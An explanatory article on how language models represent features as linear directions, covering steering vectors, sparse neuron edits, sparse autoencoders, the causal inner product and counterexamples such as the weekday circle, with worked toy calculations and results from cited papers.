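# Linear directions, sparse feature vectors and editing in language models

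## Neurons, activation vectors and edits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, layer after layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They use the word "feature" for a property, such as the text being in French, that the model may represent and use. Many of their methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If the hypothesis is right, adding a vector that points in the French direction should push the model towards French. A further claim is that such an edit is cleaner, making the intended change and little else, when the added vector is sparse, meaning that it has nonzero entries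 for only a few neurons.

Researchers have tried the French edit in several ways. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 the English prompt "Artificial intelligence is important because" and changed one learned feature at one layer. The model continued with "c'est le futur" and stayed in French. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with 70 questions in each of 32 languages, compares a range of edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how often the answers are in the target language with how relevant a second model judges them to be. Asking for French in the prompt scored about 67. Adding a single vector at layer 20 scored 96.4, and raising the activations of a small set of neurons scored 96.5. French is one of the easier targets. Averaged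 over all 32 languages, adding a vector scored 84.5 and raising neuron activations scored 80.1.

An edit to "few neurons" can change more numbers than a vector edit at a single layer. The vector edit changes every coordinate at that layer, which is 4,096 numbers per token. The neuron edit works in a different part of the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or 458,752 in total. Five percent of those, the largest share that *CLaS-Bench* tried, is nearly 23,000.

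### One token through a layer

Llama and Gemma are both transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The model first turns a token into a vector, of 4,096 numbers in the 8B Llama. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer $l$ updates the stream at each token position by

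$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

The vector $a^{(l)}$ is the attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector $m^{(l)}$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Both have 4,096 entries, like the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

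The neurons sit inside the MLP block, which expands its 4,096 inputs to 14,336 hidden activations and then compresses them back to 4,096. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer. Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each of these by three weight vectors. Two of them act on the input $u$, a rescaled copy of the residual stream:

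$$h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot u)\,(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot u)$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones close to zero. (Gemma uses a close relative.) Because the second factor can have either sign, the activation $h_i$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The remaining weight vector, $v_i$, is the neuron's output vector, and the MLP output is a sum over neurons, each activation times that neuron's output vector:

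$$m = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use this sum to translate between the two spaces. A pattern $z$ over the neurons becomes the vector $\sum_i z_i v_i$ in the residual stream. Adding $b$ to neuron $i$ adds $b\,v_i$ to the stream, which generally changes all 4,096 of its numbers. The translation back is not unique, because with 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 outputs, many patterns of neuron activity produce the same $m$. Some of those patterns may involve far fewer neurons than others.

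### Privileged bases

Counting a vector's nonzero entries is only informative if the axes are meaningful. An arrow of length 5 along the first of four axes has coordinates $(5, 0, 0, 0)$, but rotating the axes can change its coordinates to $(4, 2, 2, 1)$. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, usually by applying a nonlinearity to each one separately.

The neurons are a privileged basis for the hidden activations of the MLP. For example, ReLU, the simplest nonlinearity, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU doesn't change this, so rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The network would therefore compute a different function if its neurons lay along other axes.

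No such step ties down the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another. Rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, replace each reading matrix $W$ by $WR^\top$ and multiply each writing matrix by $R$. Every layer then receives the same input as before, since

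$$(WR^\top)(Rr) = Wr$$

The model behaves the same even though every coordinate has changed, so the residual stream has no privileged basis. Attention and MLP outputs are in the same space as the stream, so they have no privileged basis either.

In trained models, residual coordinates are not always arbitrary. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates in a typical layer took on extreme values, which should not happen if no coordinate is special. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. The favoured coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training. The researchers provisionally blamed Adam, the usual training algorithm,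 which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, names Adam as the cause in its title. Only the neurons have a reason to be special that comes from the architecture.

### Directions, probes and edits in four dimensions

Take an imaginary MLP with only four neurons. Suppose that its average activation vector is $\mu_F = (5, 3, 2, 2)$ on French text and $\mu_E = (1, 1, 0, 1)$ on English text. The difference-in-means vector is

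$$z = \mu_F - \mu_E = (4, 2, 2, 1)$$

Its length is $\sqrt{16+4+4+1} = 5$. A direction is a vector of length 1, and dividing by the length gives one:

$$d = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} = (0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$$

The projection of an activation vector $x$ onto $d$ measures how strongly the feature is present. For an English token with $x = (1, 2, 0, 1)$ it is

$$d \cdot x = 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.8$$

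The French average projects to 6.4 and the English average to 1.4, so 1.8 is a very English reading.

A probe is a simple classifier that turns such a reading into a decision. The usual linear probe learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $c$ from labelled examples, and outputs the probability

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

With $w = d$ and $c = -3.9$, the boundary is halfway between the two averages, and the English token gets a probability of about 0.11. Training usually produces a different $w$, and a vector that detects a feature well may not work well for changing it. The probes in *CLaS-Bench* classified languages with more than 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 onward, but adding the probe's direction to the stream scored only 48.6 on average, compared with 84.5 for the difference in means.

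Steering by addition means adding a multiple of a fixed vector while the model runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods, write it in essentially this form:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

With strength $\alpha = 5$, the English token becomes $(5, 4, 2, 2)$. Its projection rises from 1.8 to 6.8, and the probe now gives French a probability of 0.95.

Ablation by projection removes the feature's component instead:

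$$x' = x - (d \cdot x)\,d$$

Here the result is $(-0.44,\ 1.28,\ -0.72,\ 0.64)$, whose projection onto $d$ is zero. Steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas ablation subtracts an amount that depends on how strongly the feature was present. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this subtraction at every layer and token position to study how models refuse harmful requests. Ablating a direction that the model relies on should reduce its performance, and sometimes it does. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a direction for positive versus negative sentiment, and the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences by sentiment.

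All of these operations change or read all four neurons. The neuron edit for French is different. The makers of *CLaS-Bench* first measured how often each neuron is active in each language, over 10 million tokens per language, and kept the neurons whose activity is concentrated in few languages. The edit then raises those neurons and, in its more effective version, also sets neurons for other languages to zero. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, give the rule for raising them by addition. For each selected neuron $i$,

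$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the neuron's average activation on text in the target language. They prefer addition to overwriting the activation with a fixed value, because addition keeps what the context had already contributed.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) writes both the difference-in-means edit and the neuron edit as a strength $\kappa$ times a fixed vector $z$. In the difference-in-means edit, $z$ is the difference between two averages, and any of its entries can be nonzero. In the neuron edit, $z$ is zero on at least 95 percent of neurons. The two vectors belong to different spaces, since the first acts on the residual stream and the second on MLP hidden activations.

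In the toy example, raising the projection by 5 through the first neuron alone requires adding $5/0.8 = 6.25$ to its activation, which gives $(7.25, 2, 0, 1)$ and again a projection of 6.8. This edit changes one neuron, while the dense edit changes four, but it moves the activation vector by 6.25 instead of 5. Any other shift that raises the projection by 5 is longer than the dense edit along $d$.

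### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means needs someone to name the feature and collect examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

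where $b$ is a fixed bias vector, the $d_i$ are the dictionary directions and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. An encoder computes those activations with a matrix, a bias and a ReLU, so most of them can be exactly zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty is what keeps the number of active features low. Their SAEs worked on an MLP with 512 neurons, and the largest had 131,072 features. Dictionaries can usefully be this large because models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

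SAEs can also be used to edit activations. Chou and colleagues encoded Gemma's residual stream into 16,384 feature activations, raised one feature's activation by its average difference between French and English sentences, decoded the change and added it to the stream. Since the decoder is linear, this is ordinary steering by addition, with that feature's dictionary direction as the vector.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

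Papers in this field use "sparse" in three senses. The first describes a feature that is rarely present in text. Most web pages contain no Korean, so the feature "this text is in Korean" is absent for the great majority of tokens. Bricken and colleagues use this sense when they describe features as sparse in the training data. This sparsity is a property of the data and doesn't depend on which vector the model uses for Korean.

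A sparse code, by contrast, describes a single activation vector using only a few active features. Suppose an SAE for the four-neuron MLP has six directions, the second of which is $d$, and a bias of zero. The code $(0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has one active feature out of six. It represents the activation vector $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, which has no zeros.

A neuron-sparse vector is a feature vector with nonzero entries on only a few neurons, such as $(6.25, 0, 0, 0)$. Shafran and colleagues produce such vectors by keeping a fixed percentage of the largest entries in each feature and setting the rest to zero. The penalty in an ordinary SAE applies to the code, not to the entries of the dictionary directions, so those directions need not be neuron-sparse.

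A feature can be common in text and still depend on few neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) traced the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an" largely to six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

The claim about cleaner edits concerns neuron-sparse vectors. The one-feature French edit in Gemma does not test this claim. Although the edit changes only one entry of the feature code, the vector that reaches the residual stream may be nonzero in every coordinate.

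## What it means for a feature to be a linear direction

Researchers noticed linear structure in language models well before they had a name for the hypothesis. In word vectors from 2013, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". A 2022 article on small artificial networks, in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, popularised the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The papers do not all mean the same thing by it.

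### All features, or some of them

Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks the weak claim has considerable evidence behind it and calls the strong one "much more speculative". Finding many features that are directions doesn't show that the rest are too. Lee and colleagues add that researchers who try only linear tools can't rule out that a non-linear tool would have done better.

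Smith also doubts that a network must store everything it knows as a feature. A chess program could move its knights correctly through many small heuristics, with no vector that stands for the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. If a language model knows some things tacitly, no list of directions will include them, however long it is. The strong reading can still hold if "feature" means only what a network stores explicitly, but it then covers less of what the network does.

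### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Even for one feature, "is a direction" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims, which are easiest to see for the concept male/female:

- Subspace: the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on all point the same way.
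- Measurement: a linear probe can read the probability of "female" from the model's activation vector.
- Intervention: adding a suitable fixed vector changes male to female without changing other concepts.

The intervention claim already requires a clean edit, because the other concepts must not change. One claim can also hold without another. In *CLaS-Bench*, the probes identified the language almost perfectly, but their directions were poor steering vectors.

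Park and colleagues connect the three claims at the model's output. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final activation vector for a context $x$. Each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, which is its row in the matrix that produces the scores for the next token. The model's probabilities are

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

When we compare two tokens, the denominators cancel:

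$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If every male–female pair of tokens differs by a positive multiple of one vector, $\bar\gamma$, then the projection of $\lambda(x)$ onto $\bar\gamma$ determines the odds for each pair, apart from a scale factor that depends on the pair. The subspace claim about tokens therefore implies the measurement claim about contexts.

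Intervening means adding a different vector, $\bar\lambda$, to the context. This changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $\bar\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$. For a clean edit, this change should be positive, and the corresponding change should be zero for any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because the output can't switch to both languages at once.

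### The causal inner product

A toy vocabulary of four words shows why reading and writing can need different vectors. Give the words these two-dimensional unembedding vectors:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (0, 0) | roi (1, 1) |
| Female | queen (2, 0) | reine (3, 1) |

The gender difference is $(2,0)$ in both languages, and the language difference is $(1,1)$ for both genders, so the subspace claim holds exactly. Adding $(2,0)$ to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, as intended, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 2, so the gender edit makes the output more French. Adding $(2,-2)$ instead still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

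Park and colleagues find the clean vector by changing how they measure angles. Their causal inner product is any inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. The one they use in practice is

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. For the four words,

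$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

The ordinary dot product of the gender and language differences is 2, but their causal inner product is 0. Multiplying the gender difference $(2,0)$ by the inverse covariance gives $(2,-2)$, which is the clean steering vector. In general,

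$$\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma$$

The inner product unifies the vector used to read a concept with the vector used to change it. One matrix converts the first into the second, and both come from pairs of words.

Training constrains only the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for measuring angles between concepts. If we replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the predictions stay the same but the angles can change. The inverse covariance comes from an extra assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, knowing that a random word is French should barely help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves one free parameter per dimension. Park and colleagues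 set all of them to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principled reason to.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, plurals and language pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words of a pair lined up much more closely with the direction estimated from the other pairs than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added a large enough multiple of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" rose from fourth place among the predicted next words to first.

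Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this would happen anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for a model with 2,048 dimensions. Using the inverse covariance also pushes vectors towards orthogonality, since it amounts to whitening, a transformation that spreads the token vectors out as evenly as possible. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the token vectors orthogonal, and any invented set of categories would pass the orthogonality test.

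A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". Golechha and colleagues reran its analysis with deliberately bad inputs. They found orthogonality between categories filled with random objects, between joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions, and between concepts in a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

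Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart. But the objection doesn't explain the agreement between word pairs. Random vectors would be nearly orthogonal to each other, and "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are not. The objection doesn't undermine the steering result either. Whitening also seems to be useful, since *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix without it. That may be because whitening evens out the scale of the data, which would help training whether or not the causal explanation is right.

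### A version that an experiment can refute

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak reading, which most papers rely on, is hardly a hypothesis. It says that some features are directions, so finding a feature that isn't one doesn't contradict it. Smith later explained in comments on the essay that "well supported" meant only that examples of linear directions are easy to find, and conceded that this is a bit vague.

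Confirmations also give little general support, since each one concerns a particular feature in a particular model. The gender that separates "king" from "queen" is not obviously the same feature as gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity has to specify the model $M$, the layer $l$, the feature $f$ and the distribution of texts $\mathcal{D}$. Changing just one of them can reverse the answer. Linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello were 62 to 75 percent accurate when the feature was "black or white piece" and 99 percent accurate when it was "my piece or yours". Results also depend on the data, as when GloVe word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and under 30 percent in a larger one.

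Their definition has two parts, because a feature can be readable from a layer without the model using it. The first part concerns formation. Write $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ for the activation vector of text $x$ at layer $l$, and $y_f(x)$ for the true value of the feature. The function $\ell_f$ scores a prediction against the true value, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error that the researcher will tolerate. The feature is linearly represented if

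$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, there must be one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ that recover the feature's value from that layer's activation vectors, with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on texts of that kind. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means at least 99 percent accuracy.

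The second part concerns use. The researcher specifies an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$, such as adding a steering vector, and replaces

$$\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \mathcal{I}_f\big(\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)\big)$$

A model uses its representation of a feature if editing that representation changes the output as a change in the feature itself would. A probe can't establish this on its own, since it can rely on anything that correlates with its target. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on that text could learn to rely partly on whether the text is about men.

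This definition is much easier to test than the weak reading, but the researcher chooses $\varepsilon$, and almost any feature qualifies if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may simply have picked the wrong vector, as with the probe directions in *CLaS-Bench*.

### Weekdays on a circle

One good counterexample is enough to damage the strong reading. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations that each group rebuilds. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

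Number the days from Monday, $\alpha = 0$, to Sunday, $\alpha = 6$. An idealised version of the circle is

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
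| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

No single direction captures this arrangement. The projection onto the horizontal axis is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tilting the axis by 10 degrees gives all seven days different values, but not in weekly order: they run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

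There is no steering vector for "one day later" either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, at an angle of about 136 degrees. This is between Wednesday and Thursday, so the edit moves Thursday slightly backwards. A rotation by 51.4 degrees advances every day by one, but it multiplies the vector by a matrix instead of adding something to it.

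Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional pattern as a counterexample only if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail the first condition if they varied independently, and dog breeds would fail the second if each had its own direction. The weekday circle came close to meeting both conditions.

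The circle also affects the models' answers. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the starting day's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 of the 49 right, about as many as guessing would give. Its circle satisfies the formation half of Lee and colleagues' definition, but there is no sign that GPT-2 uses it on this task.

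Defenders of the hypothesis have a reply: a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a two-dimensional linear subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, report that Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 article, regards the linear part of the hypothesis as more important than the one-dimensional part. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in this sense. So, in effect, does the definition of Lee and colleagues, even though their survey lists the circle among the counterexamples. Their $W$ can have several rows. Give it one row per day, pointing at that day's place on the circle, and the score for day $k$ becomes

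$$\mathrm{circle}(k)\cdot\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \cos\frac{2\pi(k-\alpha)}{7}$$

This is largest when $k = \alpha$, so an ordinary linear probe identifies every weekday correctly.

Letting a feature be a linear subspace instead of a single direction accommodates the days of the week, but it makes the hypothesis weaker. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional subspace, so finding that the days lie in a subspace is informative only if the subspace is small. Two dimensions for seven days is small enough to be interesting. However, a researcher can't move the model through the week by adding more or less of a single vector. To edit a weekday, the researcher has to know which day the model currently represents, or overwrite both coordinates.

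Newer evidence suggests that the days are more like separate directions than the circle implies. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the arcs between the days. When they moved an early activation vector around the circle at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the representation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally long step outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

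Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't produce activations along the arc between them either. The activation vector instead moved towards the centre along one day's direction. This looks like seven directions in a plane, with the vector's length representing something like confidence. Neighbouring directions would overlap a lot, with a cosine of 0.62 if all seven were evenly spaced. Weekdays are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently.

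### Numbers on a spiral, positions by size

The reply about subspaces also covers numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, or spiral. With a single period of 10, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{10}\right)$$

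The first coordinate is an ordinary direction for size. The other two place the last digit on a circle, so 17 and 27 differ only in the first coordinate. The models add numbers by adding angles, as with hours on a clock. For 7 + 5, the angles 252° and 180° sum to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the angle for a last digit of 2.

A model could add numbers along the size direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that it doesn't do so because that direction is noisy, and preliminary tests on GPT-J, one of the models, suggested that linear addition would be considerably less accurate. This is plausible because neighbouring numbers on a line from 0 to 99 are only about one percent of the range apart, while on the circle for the last digit they are 36 degrees apart.

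Csordás and colleagues found a harder case for the hypothesis in a different architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything in a single hidden vector. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The natural linear solution gives each position its own subspace. To test for it, they looked for separate sets of dimensions that they could swap between two sequences to change only the symbols at the chosen positions. This worked 100 percent of the time in networks with 1,024 hidden units and 91 percent of the time with 512. It never worked with 48 or 64, although those networks still repeated at least 95 percent of sequences correctly.

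The small networks store position by magnitude. Every symbol uses the same directions wherever it occurs, but the network scales it by a factor that depends on its position. A one-dimensional example shows the problem this causes. Let symbol A be $+1$ and B be $-1$, with scale 1 for the first position and 0.3 for the second. The four possible sequences give

$$AA = 1.3,\qquad AB = 0.7,\qquad BA = -0.7,\qquad BB = -1.3$$

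Along the line, the second symbol runs A, B, A, B, so no single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. A decoder has to work out the first symbol and subtract it before it can read the second. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling a layer off an onion.

In the toy example, the intervention claim holds for the second symbol even though the measurement claim does not, because changing that symbol from A to B always means adding $-0.6$, whatever the first symbol is. Csordás and colleagues intervened in the same way, adding the difference between two symbol vectors at the scale for the chosen position. Their intervention succeeded 83 percent of the time with 48 hidden units and 87 percent with 64.

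Treating a feature as a small subspace doesn't save the strong reading here, because all the positions share the same subspace. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, since these were tiny networks trained on a single artificial task, and the larger ones learned linear solutions. Networks may use magnitude when they lack the capacity for a linear solution.

### Why training might produce directions

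In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give the main theory of why training would make so many features directions. They describe each token by a list $c$ of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context $d$ settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. The model learns a vector $f(d)$ for each context and $g(c)$ for each token, and predicts the next token from their dot products, as in Park and colleagues' formula.

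Take one concept, say female, and let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the token vectors with the concept on and off, while the other concepts stay as they are in $c$. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of female against male are the same as they are overall. This is true, for example, if the concepts are independent. A model that has learned these odds satisfies

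$$f(d)\cdot\Delta_c = \log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}$$

for every $c$ and every such $d$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $c$. So "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with all of these context vectors, and can differ only in directions that the contexts don't use. Apart from those directions, the two differences are equal.

Real concepts are rarely this independent, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and the formula approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Training therefore keeps increasing the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", and likewise for "woman" and "man". In a simplified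 version of this problem, with the context vectors held fixed, they prove that gradient descent turns all these differences towards the same direction, the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. The evidence was weaker in Llama 2. Differences between French and Spanish contexts lined up better with differences between French and Spanish words than with unrelated concepts, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is messier than their model and that some abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

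A more basic limit is that the theory's proofs cover only the last layer, because $f(d)$ is the vector multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix. The causal inner product has the same limit. Most interpretability work concerns earlier layers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), for example, states the hypothesis as a claim about intermediate layers. According to Lee and colleagues, experiments also find the clearest linear structure there. One broad study of a 28-layer model got its best probing and steering results at layer 15 and found non-linear representations most often in the last layers. The theorems can't justify a steering vector at layer 15, and they don't explain why steering works better there than at the last layer.

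Lee and colleagues treat the question of why features are linear as an open problem and mention two partial explanations. One is that linear features are easy to retrieve. This fits the architecture, since every layer reads the residual stream through a matrix, but they call the idea largely speculative. The other is that linearity depends on frequency in the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map from subject to object worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together, such as country and capital, and failed for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Nobody has yet shown that the frequency causes the linearity.

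### Fillers and roles

A 2026 proposal starts from a different weakness. If an activation vector is just a sum of feature vectors, it can represent what is in a sentence but not how the parts fit together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this a "bag of features" and point out that most computer programs use much richer data structures. In a plain sum, "the chef will see the linguist" and "the linguist will see the chef" have the same representation.

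Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, revive an older solution, the tensor product representation. It pairs each content item, or filler, with the role it plays, and adds up the pairs:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector, which gives a table of numbers. Let the subject role be $(1,0)$ and the object role $(0,1)$, and let "chef" be $(1,2)$ and "linguist" $(3,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

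$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A plain sum would give $(4,3)$ for both.

This structure produces linear directions. Changing the subject from "chef" to "linguist" always adds $(2,-1)\otimes(1,0)$, whatever the object is, while the same change in the object adds a different vector. The structure also allows linear probes. Multiplying the first table by the subject role is a linear map, and it gives back $(1,2)$, or "chef". This works because the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The small GRUs don't meet this condition because their roles are single numbers, such as 1 and 0.3, and any two nonzero numbers are multiples of each other. On this account, features are linearly readable when the network has room for independent roles.

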